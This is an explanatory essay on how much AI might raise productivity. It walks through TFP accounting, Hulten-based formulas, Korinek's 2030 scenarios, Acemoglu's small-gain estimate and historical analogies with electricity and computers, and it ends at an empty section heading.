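# Whether AI Will Raise Productivity in the Next Few Decades, and What That Would Require

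## What productivity growth is and how AI could raise it

Productivity is the amount of goods and services an economy produces from a given amount of work, equipment and other inputs. When it grows, people can have more without working more, and over decades its growth accounts for most of the rise in living standards. Output per hour in American business has grown by about 2 percent a year since the late 1980s, which doubles it roughly every 35 years. AI could speed up this growth because it now writes software, drafts documents, answers customers and does parts of scientific research, work that employers previously had to pay people to do. Economists disagree widely about how much growth it will add. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) compares published forecasts for the next decade, which range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points of extra growth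 a year.

### Output per hour and output per unit of input

Statisticians track two kinds of productivity. Labour productivity is output per hour worked, after removing inflation. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined, where capital means the equipment, buildings, software and other assets a business uses in production. A small trench-digging firm can illustrate the difference. The numbers for this example come from *What’s the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?*, an explainer by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which measures both. The explainer spreads the numbers over three companies.

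Ten people with shovels dig a mile of trench in an eight-hour day. That is 80 hours of work, or 66 feet of trench per hour. The owner then buys an excavator and keeps two workers, who still dig a mile a day. Output per hour rises fivefold, to 330 feet. But the excavator costs as much as the eight workers who left, so the firm uses the same quantity of inputs to dig the same trench, and its total factor productivity (TFP) does not change. Economists call an increase in equipment, buildings or software per hour worked capital deepening. The following year the owner gets better at scheduling jobs, and the same two people with the same excavator dig a mile and a half a day. Labour productivity and TFP both rise by half, since the inputs are the same.

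AI can raise the firm's output per hour by either route. Suppose the firm also employs a clerk to prepare quotes, and an AI system takes over the job. If the system costs as much as the clerk did, output per hour rises but TFP doesn't change. If it costs a tenth as much, the saving is a gain in TFP. The size of the gain therefore depends on what it costs to have AI do the work, including the pay for time spent checking the quotes, as well as on whether AI can do it.

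Nobody observes a country's TFP directly. The Congressional Research Service's *Productivity Growth* (2025) describes it as a residual, the growth in output that measured growth in capital and labour does not explain. The residual includes the effects of new technology, better management and economies of scale, as well as any error in counting machines or hours. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), labour productivity in US private business outside farming grew by 2.2 percent in 2025. Capital deepening contributed 0.9 percentage points, TFP 0.8 points and a more educated and experienced workforce 0.4 points (the parts do not add up exactly because of rounding).

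### A higher level or a faster rate

In the year the trench firm buys its excavator, its output per hour grows by 400 percent, but the next year, with the same machine and the same habits, it does not grow at all. The firm remains five times as productive as before for as long as it runs an excavator, so the purchase raised the level of its productivity but not the long-term growth rate. According to the Congressional Research Service, one-time improvements bring one-time increases, and productivity grows faster over the longer term only if improvements are sustained.

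While a technology is still spreading, it is hard to tell from national statistics whether it will raise productivity once or make it grow faster permanently, because firms adopt it at different times. If a technology makes every firm 10 percent more productive and takes ten years to spread, the economy grows by nearly one extra percentage point a year for a decade, and then the extra growth stops. Someone looking at the figures in year six could easily think the faster growth was permanent.

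Small differences in annual growth become large over a few decades. An extra 0.1 percentage point of growth a year for 30 years leaves an economy about 3 percent larger than it would have been. An extra half point leaves it 16 percent larger, and an extra full point about 35 percent larger. If the extra point lasts only ten years, the economy ends up about 10 percent larger and stays that way. At the far end of the range, an economy growing by 30 percent a year, which economists call explosive growth, would double in under three years.

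General-purpose technologies spread widely, keep improving and prompt further inventions. Earlier ones mostly raised the level of productivity rather than its long-run growth rate. AI Frontiers cites electricity and computers, each of which made people permanently richer, though growth then settled back towards its trend. The argument that AI might be different is that sustained growth comes from new ideas, the number of human researchers has always limited their supply, and AI that could do research itself would loosen that limit.

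### The formula behind many of the forecasts

Forecasters usually estimate the effect on the level of productivity first, and many use a short formula based on Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Suppose contract review takes 1 percent of all spending in an economy, and AI makes it 20 percent cheaper. The economy can then produce everything it did before with 0.2 percent fewer resources, so TFP rises by about 0.2 percent. To a first approximation, it doesn't matter whether people use the freed resources for more contract reviews or for something else, because in an efficient economy the last dollar yields about the same value wherever it is spent. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied the theorem to AI and estimated a productivity gain of about 0.7 percent over ten years. A growing number of economists have adopted the method.

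Adding up the savings across all the tasks that AI touches gives:

**TFP gain ≈ labour share × affected share × diffusion × saving per task**

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers, about 0.6 in the United States. The formula includes it because AI saves labour, and pay makes up only that share of total costs. The affected share is the share of work, weighted by pay, that AI can help with. Diffusion is the fraction of that work that people do with AI. The saving per task is the fall in a task's cost when people use AI for it.

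*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for the United States at the start of 2030. AI can help with 30 percent of the economy's work, people use it for 40 percent of that, and it lowers the cost of each such task by 0.45 in logarithms, which economists prefer because successive gains can be added. This means the task costs 36 percent less, or the same money buys 57 percent more of it. Multiplying these three numbers by 0.6 gives a TFP gain of about 3 percent (0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032).

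This result is the same whether AI does a task outright (automation) or makes the person who does it faster (augmentation), because it depends only on the fall in cost. The formula covers only savings on work that people already do. It leaves out products that do not exist yet and what firms spend on retraining and reorganising before the savings arrive. It is also accurate only for fairly small changes.

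### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues consider three scenarios, which they call modest, substantial and extreme. The example is the substantial one. In the table, the "by the formula" row is the product of the four factors, with a labour share of 0.6 throughout. The rows below it come from the full model used by Korinek and colleagues, and the gains in TFP, capital and GDP are relative to an economy without AI.

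| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected share | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Diffusion | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Saving per task (in logarithms) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| TFP gain by the formula | 0.7% | 3.2% | 14.4% |
| TFP gain in the full model | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Extra capital | 2.3% | 13.8% | 56.3% |
| Extra GDP | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year (2.0% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

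The extreme TFP gain is twenty times the modest one because the formula multiplies the differences between their inputs. The affected share is 2.5 times as large, diffusion 3 times and the saving per task 2.7 times. Very rapid adoption alone would not produce the extreme result. With diffusion at 0.60 and the other inputs at their modest values, the gain would be about 2 percent. The same multiplication helps explain why forecasters who differ moderately on each input can differ so much on the total.

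All three scenarios start from the same estimates of how far AI had spread by mid-2026. Korinek and colleagues set the affected share at 0.14, based on a measure of the tasks on which people make significant use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. They set diffusion at 0.10, lower than the 18 percent of firms that a US Census Bureau survey found using AI in late 2025, because a firm that has adopted AI still uses it on few of its tasks. The saving per task starts at between 0.30 and 0.45, in line with field trials and the experience of leading firms. With these values, the formula implies that AI had raised American TFP by 0.3 or 0.4 percent in total. A gain that small would be hard to find in official statistics, because average labour productivity growth has varied between 1.5 and 2.7 percent a year across business cycles since 2000.

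The values for 2030 are assumptions, and those for the affected share span the range of published ratings of what AI could feasibly do. The model excludes robots and applies AI only to office, professional, sales and management occupations, which employ 62 percent of American workers. An affected share of 0.50 therefore means that AI can do four-fifths of the work in those jobs.

At the extreme end, the simple formula gives 14.4 percent, higher than the full model's 13.4 percent. As a task becomes cheaper, people spend a smaller share of their money on it if they cannot easily substitute it for other things, so each further fall in its cost matters less. Bottleneck tasks, which AI cannot do and other work depends on, strengthen this effect.

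GDP rises by more than twice as much as TFP in every scenario because, as in the excavator example, the economy ends up with more capital for every hour of work. When AI takes over a task outright, chips, servers, data centres and software do the work an employee used to do. Returns on capital rise, so investors supply more of it. This capital deepening adds to GDP but leaves TFP unchanged. Capital earns about 40 percent of income in the model, so each extra percent of capital adds roughly 0.4 percent to GDP. In the modest scenario, 2.3 percent more capital adds 0.9 percent to GDP and TFP adds 0.7 percent, for a total of 1.6 percent. In the substantial scenario, capital adds about 5.5 percent and TFP 3.1 percent, but slightly higher unemployment reduces the total to 8.3 percent.

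Unlike the TFP figures, the GDP figures therefore depend on how readily the extra capital arrives. When Korinek and colleagues make capital harder to obtain, the substantial gain in GDP shrinks from 8.3 to 6.4 percent and the extreme one from 32 to 21 percent. With unlimited capital at today's return, the gains grow to 10 and 43 percent. Some of the extra output also goes to replacing worn-out capital. In the model, capital is worth 3.5 times annual GDP and a twentieth of it wears out each year, so replacing the extra equipment would absorb more than two of the 8.3 percentage points, and computer chips age much faster than that.

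Labour productivity rises further if fewer people work. In the extreme scenario, unemployment reaches 11.9 percent, so a smaller workforce produces a third more output, and output per worker is about 45 percent higher than without AI.

Nearly all of the 15.4 percent annual growth comes from the economy moving to a higher level as AI takes on more work, rather than from a permanent acceleration. The model also allows for slightly faster invention, because research receives the same share of GDP with or without AI, so a larger economy spends more on research. If the economy were 5 percent larger, TFP growth would rise from 1.00 to at most 1.05 percent a year, and even in the extreme scenario the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger by 2030. Korinek and colleagues think this effect is probably too low, because their model leaves out the loop in which AI research produces better AI, which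 then does more research. Without that loop, the model cannot generate explosive growth, whatever numbers are put into it.

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and do not offer them as predictions. Their paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, and *What will our economic future look like?*, published by the AI company Anthropic, credits the model to the company's own economics team. Because Anthropic sells AI, it has an interest in people expecting large effects from it. That is a reason to examine the 2030 inputs closely, but less of a reason to distrust the arithmetic, which anyone can repeat with smaller numbers. Outside economists, including Acemoglu, commented on a draft without endorsing its conclusions. According to Anthropic, some reviewers saw the extreme scenario as more of a thought experiment, some thought the modest one understated what the data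 already show, and more than one argued that the model may underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. The three scenarios hardly differ before 2028, but Korinek told Axios for *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) that he expects the next year or two to show how quickly AI's abilities and use are growing.

Forecasts of AI's effect on productivity fall into three broad groups. Acemoglu and others who expect small gains think AI will be useful for a limited part of the economy's work and will bring only moderate savings there. Those who expect large but slow gains compare AI to electricity, because they think it will eventually reach most industries but firms must first retrain people, reorganise and invest. The bank Goldman Sachs also sees AI this way, and AI Frontiers puts the bank's forecast at 1.5 percentage points of extra productivity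 growth a year for a decade. Those who expect AI to multiply economic growth think it will come to do most of what people do, including the research that produces new ideas, so that growth itself speeds up, perhaps to 30 percent a year. The three groups disagree about how much time AI saves on a task after someone has checked the result, how much of a real job it can do without a person filling the gaps, and what firms must change to turn saved time into output. They also disagree about how much the work AI cannot do holds back everything else, and whether there will be enough capital, chips and electricity to run it.

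## The case that the gains will be small

The argument that AI will add little to productivity rests largely on a calculation by Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and 2024 Nobel laureate. Acemoglu accepts that AI saves time on many tasks, but he thinks these tasks make up only about a fifth of the economy's work. He expects that within ten years firms will find AI worth using on less than a quarter of them, and that labour costs will fall by about a quarter where firms use it. The product of these fractions is small, and he concludes that AI will raise TFP by about 0.7 percent over a decade.

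### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu bases the affected share on a 2024 study by Eloundou and colleagues. They took about 19,000 task descriptions from O*NET, a US database of occupations, and had the AI model GPT-4 rate how much of each task AI could do. The ratings allow for software that developers might later build on existing models. Acemoglu counts a task only if AI could do more than half of it, which leaves 4,089 tasks. After weighting occupations by pay, he gets an affected share of 20 percent.

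Using AI on a task can cost more than it saves, so Acemoglu also needs to know how much of this work firms could profitably give to AI. He takes that figure from another 2024 study, by Svanberg and colleagues, which compared the costs and benefits of automating work with computer vision (software that interprets images). They estimated that within ten years firms could profitably automate 23 percent of the tasks that computer vision could do. Acemoglu applies that percentage to the 20 percent of the economy's work that he counts as affected by AI, and so estimates that AI will change 4.6 percent of all work (0.20 × 0.23).

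Acemoglu takes the saving per task from two experiments published in 2023. People doing short writing tasks finished 40 percent faster with ChatGPT, and customer service agents resolved problems 14 percent faster with an AI assistant, for an average of 27 percent. He leaves out a third experiment, in which programmers finished 56 percent faster, because it tested a single well-defined job for which the AI tool had extensive training. Labour makes up 53.5 percent of costs in the industries concerned, so a 27 percent saving on labour lowers the total cost of a task by 14.4 percent.

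These are the four factors of the usual formula, with the 23 percent standing for diffusion:

**0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066**

TFP is therefore 0.66 percent higher after ten years, which adds less than 0.07 percentage points a year to its growth. The 0.66 figure comes from the version published in *Economic Policy*. Acemoglu's first draft, from April 2024, gave 0.71 percent. Using a labour share of 0.57 instead of 0.535 would account for the difference.

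Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise GDP by 1.16 percent over the decade if capital grows in step with output, and by 1.56 percent if AI sets off an investment boom like those that followed earlier automation technologies. These figures include the effect of extra investment. He regards TFP as the better guide to how much people gain, because they have to give up some consumption to pay for that investment.

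Acemoglu considers 0.66 percent an upper limit. Fewer than 1.5 percent of American firms had invested in AI in 2019, and he expects small and medium-sized firms, which do much of the affected work, to be slow to follow. Firms that adopt a major technology also have to reorganise, which can delay the benefits for many years. He doesn't lower his estimate for either delay, but he does lower it for tasks that AI will have trouble learning.

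### Tasks with no clear measure of success

Acemoglu distinguishes tasks that are easy for AI to learn, such as boiling an egg, from hard ones, such as diagnosing a persistent cough. Anyone can see whether an egg came out right, and the result depends on a few simple choices. A cough may be caused by a rare condition or a combination of past events, and there is no large, reliable record of which diagnoses were correct. An AI system therefore has to learn mainly from what doctors usually do, and its developers can't easily tell which doctors are best. For this reason, Acemoglu expects AI to perform about as well as the average person on hard tasks, which limits how much it can save.

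The experiments behind the 27 percent saving all tested fairly easy tasks. To find out how much of the affected work is hard, Acemoglu and a research assistant sorted 500 tasks by hand and then trained a program to sort the rest. The program relied partly on the verbs in the task descriptions. Drafting, classifying and recording suggest an easy task, while advising, diagnosing and caring suggest a hard one. They classified about 73 percent of the affected work, measured by pay, as easy.

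Acemoglu keeps the 27 percent saving for easy tasks and assumes 7 percent for hard ones, half of what the customer service agents achieved. This reduces the gain in TFP from 0.66 to 0.53 percent. Nobody had measured the savings on hard tasks when he wrote, so the 7 percent is a guess, but the total does not depend much on it. If AI saved nothing on hard tasks, the gain would still be 0.48 percent.

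### The Congressional Budget Office and Penn Wharton estimates

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares economic forecasts for the US Congress, also expects a small effect. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) reports that the CBO's projections include 0.1 percentage points of extra TFP growth a year from AI over the coming decade in businesses outside farming, which make up about three-quarters of the economy. Bove (2026), in an article on immigration limits and the American workforce, reports that the CBO expects AI to make output 1 percent higher in 2036 than it would otherwise have been. The two figures are consistent, because Dynan and colleagues calculate that an extra 0.5 points of TFP growth a year would make GDP about 5 percent larger after a decade, once investment has responded, so 0.1 points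 should make it about 1 percent larger.

The CBO's estimate covers the effects of "the generative AI applications currently in production" (report quoted in Quartz's *Trump's tariffs amount to self-inflicted blows that will drag down the economy*). The agency expects these effects to be gradual because businesses usually take years to build such technologies into their work. It is unsure whether AI will speed up the creation of new products and tasks or only keep innovation going at the pace of the past two decades. The CBO's February outlook (CBO, 2026) reflects economic developments only up to 3 December 2025, so it does not account for models released since.

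The CBO's number is close to Acemoglu's, but Acemoglu offers his as an upper limit, while *CBO's Current View of the Economy From 2026 to 2028* (CBO 2026) describes the agency's projections as the middle of the range of likely outcomes. Douglas Elmendorf, a former CBO director who co-wrote the paper on fiscal policy, would now include a bigger boost from AI than 0.1 points a year. Columbia Gorge News reported that he added, "I don't think anybody can know" the real number.

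The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, has published a longer-term forecast. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon 2025) estimates that AI will raise TFP and GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035, nearly 3 percent by 2055 and 3.7 percent by 2075. Arnon uses Acemoglu's method but assumes that AI could affect 40 percent of the economy's work. Also like Acemoglu, he assumes that firms will find AI worthwhile for 23 percent of that work, so AI initially changes just under 10 percent of the total. This share rises to about 15 percent over two decades, as AI becomes profitable on more tasks and the industries that use it most grow faster. Labour savings start at 25 percent, the rough average of seven studies, and rise to 40 percent over the coming decades.

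Arnon also estimates when the gains will arrive, based on how quickly personal computers, the internet, smartphones and cloud computing spread. Typically, 40 to 50 percent of workers used such a technology within ten years of it reaching the mass market, and adoption then slowed sharply. He estimates that AI added only 0.01 percentage points to TFP growth in 2025. He projects that its contribution will reach 0.18 points in 2030, peak at about 0.2 points in the early 2030s and fall to about 0.1 by the end of that decade.

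The gains level off because each new use of AI, like the trench firm's excavator, raises productivity only once. In Arnon's forecast, most firms are using AI wherever it is profitable by the late 2030s, so few new savings remain. AI still adds a little under 0.04 percentage points a year to productivity growth after that, because industries that use it heavily also tend to have faster productivity growth and by then make up more of the economy. This accounts for nearly all of the rise in the total gain from 3 to 3.7 percent between 2055 and 2075.

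Much of this levelling off comes from the limits Arnon assumes for AI. If AI kept learning new kinds of work after the 2040s, the affected share and productivity would both keep rising. His forecast is also not independent support for Acemoglu's, because both use the same formula and the same 23 percent figure.

### Changing the inputs

The affected share of 20 percent is probably too low, even by the ratings that Acemoglu uses. Eloundou and colleagues sorted tasks into five categories by how much of each task AI could do (none, less than half, 50 to 90 percent, 90 to 99 percent, or all). For convenience, they also gave the categories evenly spaced scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. As Arnon explains, Acemoglu read these scores as percentages, so he took 0.5 to mean that AI could do half the task. He left out every task with that score, although AI could do as much as 90 percent of a task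 in that category. When Arnon includes these tasks and gives each category the midpoint of its range, the affected share comes to 40 percent. Acemoglu's narrower count would be easier to defend if firms saved little on tasks that still needed a person for much of the work, but he does not make that argument.

The 23 percent figure for diffusion has weaker support. Acemoglu acknowledges that applying an estimate for computer vision to all AI is a significant step, and says he had no other source. A factory that wants cameras to check its products may need to pay for its own data and programming, while an office can use a general-purpose chatbot with much less preparation. The true figure for language models could therefore be higher. In a case Acemoglu tests, where the cost of computer vision falls by 10 percent a year, about 30 percent of the tasks become worth automating and the gain in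 TFP rises to about 0.9 percent.

Critics also say that Acemoglu underestimates how quickly firms will adopt AI. Arnon cites a survey in which 26 percent of American workers were using generative AI at work in the second half of 2024, a somewhat faster start than earlier technologies had. Acemoglu argues in the paper that his estimate may be too generous, because few firms had invested in AI and reorganisation takes a long time. But his evidence on investment dates from 2019, before ChatGPT existed. By Korinek and colleagues' mid-2026 estimates, diffusion has already reached nearly half of what Acemoglu allows for a whole decade, and the gain in TFP has reached roughly the same share. The rest could come more slowly if firms began with the easiest uses, but his estimate of 0.66 percent no longer looks like a safe upper limit.

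Another criticism is that Acemoglu assumes AI will stay as capable as early models. This is only partly true of the affected share, because the ratings allow for future software. It is truer of the saving per task, which he takes from experiments with AI tools from 2023 or earlier and holds constant for ten years. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks in which each year of progress in leading models cut the time people needed by 8 percent. Using these results in Acemoglu's formula, with almost the same affected share, gives a gain well above his.

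If the 8 percent improvement continued for ten years on top of Acemoglu's 27 percent, the labour saving would reach 68 percent and TFP would rise by about 1.7 percent. Even if AI did the work for free, the gain would be only about 2.5 percent, because the tasks in question account for 4.6 percent of the economy and pay is about half of their cost. A much larger gain would require AI to be useful for more kinds of work, or firms to use it for more of the work it can already do.

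The table shows how far the result moves. The first four rows are Acemoglu's own figures, and the others change his published inputs.

| Inputs | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| Published inputs | 0.66% |
| Smaller savings on hard tasks | 0.53% |
| Programming experiment included in the average saving | 0.89% |
| Cost of computer vision falling by 10 percent a year | about 0.9% |
| Affected share, diffusion or saving per task doubled | 1.3% |
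| Any two of them doubled | 2.7% |
| All three doubled | 5.3% |

Doubling one input raises the gain to only about 0.13 percentage points a year. This is the strongest point in Acemoglu's favour, because a critic who corrects a single mistake still gets a modest forecast. But better AI would probably raise all three inputs together, since a more capable model can do more kinds of work, saves more time on each task and is worth using in more places. Doubling all three adds half a percentage point a year to TFP growth, the same amount that Dynan and colleagues add to the CBO's projections in three of their four illustrative scenarios. If capital grew in step with output, GDP would be about 9 percent higher after ten years. That is a substantial gain, but less than the 1.5 points a year that Goldman Sachs forecasts.

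### New products and faster science

Acemoglu agrees that new products and new kinds of work, which the formula does not count, were an important part of what electricity and the internet contributed, and that they could eventually matter more than cost savings. He leaves them out partly because they are hard to measure, but mainly because he does not expect many valuable new tasks to appear quickly while AI companies are concentrating on automation and on making money from personal data, for example through targeted advertising. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* quotes him asking, "Where will the new tasks for humans with generative AI come from?", which he doesn't think anyone knows yet.

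He also warns that some new products will raise GDP while making people worse off, such as deepfakes, manipulative advertising and tools for cyberattacks. He estimates the scale of this harm from an experiment with college students who used TikTok and Instagram. They would pay an average of $53 a month to keep using the platforms while their friends did, but also $19 a month to have everyone they knew leave, themselves included. Acemoglu treats the $19 as the net harm that accompanies each $53 of revenue. If AI added 2 percent to GDP through such products, people would be worse off by the equivalent of 0.72 percent of GDP. He calls this calculation very speculative, and it depends on treating several large industries, including all digital advertising, as if they were social media for students. The calculation is a good reason not to treat every rise in GDP as a benefit, but it gives little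 indication of how many useful products AI will create.

Acemoglu's view of new products depends on what AI companies choose to build, and he thinks they could achieve much more. For example, reliable advice from an AI system could help an electrician solve an unfamiliar fault sooner, and teachers could use AI to find out which pupils are stuck on which part of a lesson. He doubts that such gains will come unless the industry changes direction, perhaps by building different kinds of models that put reliable information ahead of humanlike conversation.

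He leaves out faster science because he thinks advances large enough to transform the economy are unlikely within ten years, though he mentions AI's successes in predicting the shapes of proteins and finding new crystal structures. His model does not test this judgement about timing. AI could speed up research well before the economy benefits, since a new drug or material still has to go through trials, investment and production.

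The ten-year limit also affects how much the other omissions matter, because Acemoglu's forecast ends in the mid-2030s, when firms may still be reorganising around AI and new products may only be starting to sell. He does not rule out revolutionary effects, although he saw no evidence of them when he wrote. His estimate could therefore prove right for the first decade even if AI raised productivity much more by 2050.

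## The case that the gains will be large but slow

Economists who expect large but slow gains regard AI as a general-purpose technology that will affect much more of the economy's work than Acemoglu assumes. Most of their estimates are that AI will add between 0.3 and 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth for a decade or more, once firms have reorganised around it.

Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, compare two electrical inventions to explain why the effects of such a technology can last. The light bulb, like the trench firm's excavator, raised productivity only once. The dynamo, which generates electricity, kept improving and also led to other inventions, including new factory layouts, and each of these raised productivity again. Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, resembles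 the dynamo. They expect it to raise the level of productivity but do not know how soon, since earlier technologies of this kind took a long time to spread through the economy.

### Electricity in factories

The economic historian Paul David made the best-known comparison of this sort in his 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer*. According to *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, a newsletter article about his work, only 3 percent of American homes had electric lighting at the turn of the century, two decades after the invention of the light bulb. *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David 2000) dates the first central power stations to 1881 and puts the electric share of factory power at about 5 percent in 1899 and 11 percent in 1904. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright 1999) reports that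 this share passed 50 percent around 1919 and reached nearly 80 percent by 1929. TFP in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades before 1919, and by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929.

The delay had a lot to do with how factories were laid out. A steam engine or water wheel turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows beneath it. Many of the first owners to buy electric motors kept this arrangement, using each motor to turn a shorter shaft for a group of machines. This saved some energy but changed little else. The large gains came when owners gave every machine its own motor. They could then place machines in the order the work passed between them, put up lighter single-storey buildings with no shafts to support, and alter one department without stopping the others. *From Shafts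 to Wires* (Devine, 1983) concludes that the energy saved mattered less than the extra output manufacturers got from the same labour and capital.

Few owners wanted to scrap a steam-powered factory that still worked, so the new layout spread mainly as they built new plants. Electricity was also slow to become cheap. Its inflation-adjusted price fell by only 1.3 percent a year from 1892 to 1902, then by 6.8 percent a year over the next decade and 10 percent a year from 1912 to 1920.

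Electricity was only part of the reason manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages, relative to prices, were 50 to 70 percent higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. Employers hired more carefully and kept workers longer, which suited factories where one person's mistake could halt the whole line. David and Wright think the surge came from the combination of electrification and the changes in the labor market, helped by heavy investment in new plants. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main branches of manufacturing, which is good evidence that the causes were general.

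### Computers in offices

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review*, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." David answered that the computer age had barely begun. Computers provided about half a percent of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1979, and only 4.9 percent in 1985. Factories had been at roughly the same stage with electricity around 1900. Firms had also started with the easiest uses. They put personal computers on desks for typing and data entry without reorganising the office, much as factory owners had attached motors to their old shafts.

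The acceleration came about eight years after Solow's remark. American TFP grew by 1.63 percent a year from 1995 to 2004, according to *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018). *The acceleration in U.S. total productivity after 1995* (Fernald and Ramnath, 2004) traces most of the improvement to industries that used information technology rather than those that made it. This fits David's account, in which the users of a technology have to find out what to do with it.

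The boom was short, however, and TFP growth fell to 0.40 percent a year from 2005 to 2017. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013), in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?*, find that labour productivity grew by just over 1.5 percent a year from 2004 to 2012, about the same as in the two decades before the boom. Information technology still accounted for more than a third of that growth, but it no longer lifted growth above its pre-boom rate.

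### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson and colleagues have a theory of why productivity can look weak while a new technology spreads. A firm that adopts one must also train people, rewrite procedures and reorganise departments. These complementary investments use up working hours, but statisticians mostly do not count the results as output. Measured productivity therefore dips at first and rises later, tracing a J.

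Suppose a firm has 100 employees, each of whom produces one unit of output a year. The firm moves five of them to redesigning its work around AI. Output drops to 95 units while hours stay the same, so measured productivity falls by 5 percent. The firm is as efficient as before, because the five people spent the year developing new procedures. If those procedures are worth five units, true output is still 100.

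The next year the five return to their old jobs, and the redesigned firm produces 110 units. Measured productivity is now 10 percent higher than at the start and 16 percent higher than during the redesign. This time the statistics slightly overstate the gain, because they count the extra output but not the asset that helps to produce it. If one unit a year covers the upkeep of the new procedures and a normal return on what the firm spent on them, the true gain in TFP is about 9 percent rather than 10.

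In a whole economy, some firms are redesigning while others already benefit. Whether official figures are too low or too high depends on how fast this unrecorded investment is growing compared with the stock of unrecorded capital that firms have already built up:

**Error in measured TFP growth = (unrecorded capital's share of income × its growth) − (unrecorded investment's share of output × its growth)**

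Suppose both shares are 3 percent. Early on, investment grows by 20 percent a year and the stock by 10 percent, so official figures understate TFP growth by 0.3 percentage points a year. Later, investment grows by 2 percent a year and the stock by 6 percent, so the figures overstate TFP growth by 0.12 percentage points a year. Once both grow at the same rate, the error disappears, even though firms keep investing.

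Since nobody records this investment, Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer it from share prices. If an extra dollar's worth of computers adds much more than a dollar to a firm's market value, they take the difference to be the value of the training, procedures and know-how that accompany the machines. Earlier research had found about $12 of market value for every dollar of computer capital, and the 2018 draft mostly uses a more cautious $10. In the version published in 2021, they calculate that American TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official figures showed, because of unrecorded investment connected with computers and software. The equivalent effect of AI was still small then, but growing.

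### How economists build the estimates

*Miracle or Myth?* (2024), by economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimates that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth over ten years, and 0.4 to 0.9 points to labour productivity growth. A later OECD paper, *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025), applies much the same method to seven large economies. It estimates 0.4 to 1.3 points of extra labour productivity growth in the United States and Britain, and 0.2 to 0.8 points in Italy and Japan, which have less finance, software and professional work.

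The calculation has three parts. Filippucci and colleagues assume that AI makes people 30 percent more productive at a task, the average of the three most precisely measured effects in the research they reviewed. They then estimate the share of tasks affected in each industry, at 50 to 80 percent in finance and software but only 10 to 30 percent in farming, mining and construction. Finally, they project that about 30 percent of American firms will use AI in their core business by 2034 if it spreads as slowly as electricity did, and about 60 percent if it spreads as fast as mobile phones did.

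The last step is generous because it assumes that a firm using AI in its core business uses it on every task where AI could help. Korinek and colleagues point out that most adopters use it on only a few. In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) repeat the exercise for 65 American industries and find a gain of up to 0.9 percentage points in annual TFP growth. This estimate accounts for the drag from industries that AI helps less, which they find to be small if customers or workers can move easily between industries.

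Aghion and Bunel (2024) make two estimates in *AI and Growth*. For the first, they assume that AI will raise productivity growth as much as earlier technologies did. Labour productivity growth in Europe rose from 1.8 percent a year before the First World War to 3.1 percent in the electrical boom of the 1920s, and in the United States it rose from 1.4 to 2.2 percent during the computer boom. They therefore expect AI to add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points to annual growth for a decade. For the second, they put new numbers into Acemoglu's formula and get an extra 0.68 points of TFP growth a year, within a range from 0.07 to 1.24. In both cases, they expect the faster growth to end once the whole economy has adopted AI.

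In 2023, Goldman Sachs economists Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani estimated that generative AI could do about a quarter of the work Americans were then paid for. They expected people whose jobs AI could partly do to spend some of the freed time producing more, and people who lost their jobs to find other work and add to output there. Together these effects would raise labour productivity growth by just under 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years. The ten years begin only once businesses have widely adopted AI, so weak growth before then would not contradict the forecast.

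Jonathan Haskel and Carol Corrado base their estimate on how much firms invest in software, research, data and other assets without physical form, and how much such assets have recently contributed to growth. They note that published estimates range from 0.12 to 3.5 points a year, and that most rely on adding up gains task by task, which they call "task accounting". A summary of a talk by Haskel, published by the research institute MS2Discovery, gives their central estimate as up to 1 point of extra labour productivity growth a year in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe. Their estimate is useful support for the others because it does not depend on the same few experiments.

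These figures differ from Acemoglu's partly because they measure different things. Goldman Sachs and Haskel forecast labour productivity, which includes the effect of extra capital, while Acemoglu's 0.07 points a year is for TFP. In the OECD's 2024 estimates, labour productivity rises about one and a half times as much as TFP. At that ratio, Goldman Sachs's 1.5 points correspond to roughly 1 point of TFP growth, close to the top of the OECD's range, and Acemoglu's figure corresponds to about 0.1 points of labour productivity growth.

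### Why these estimates are higher than Acemoglu's

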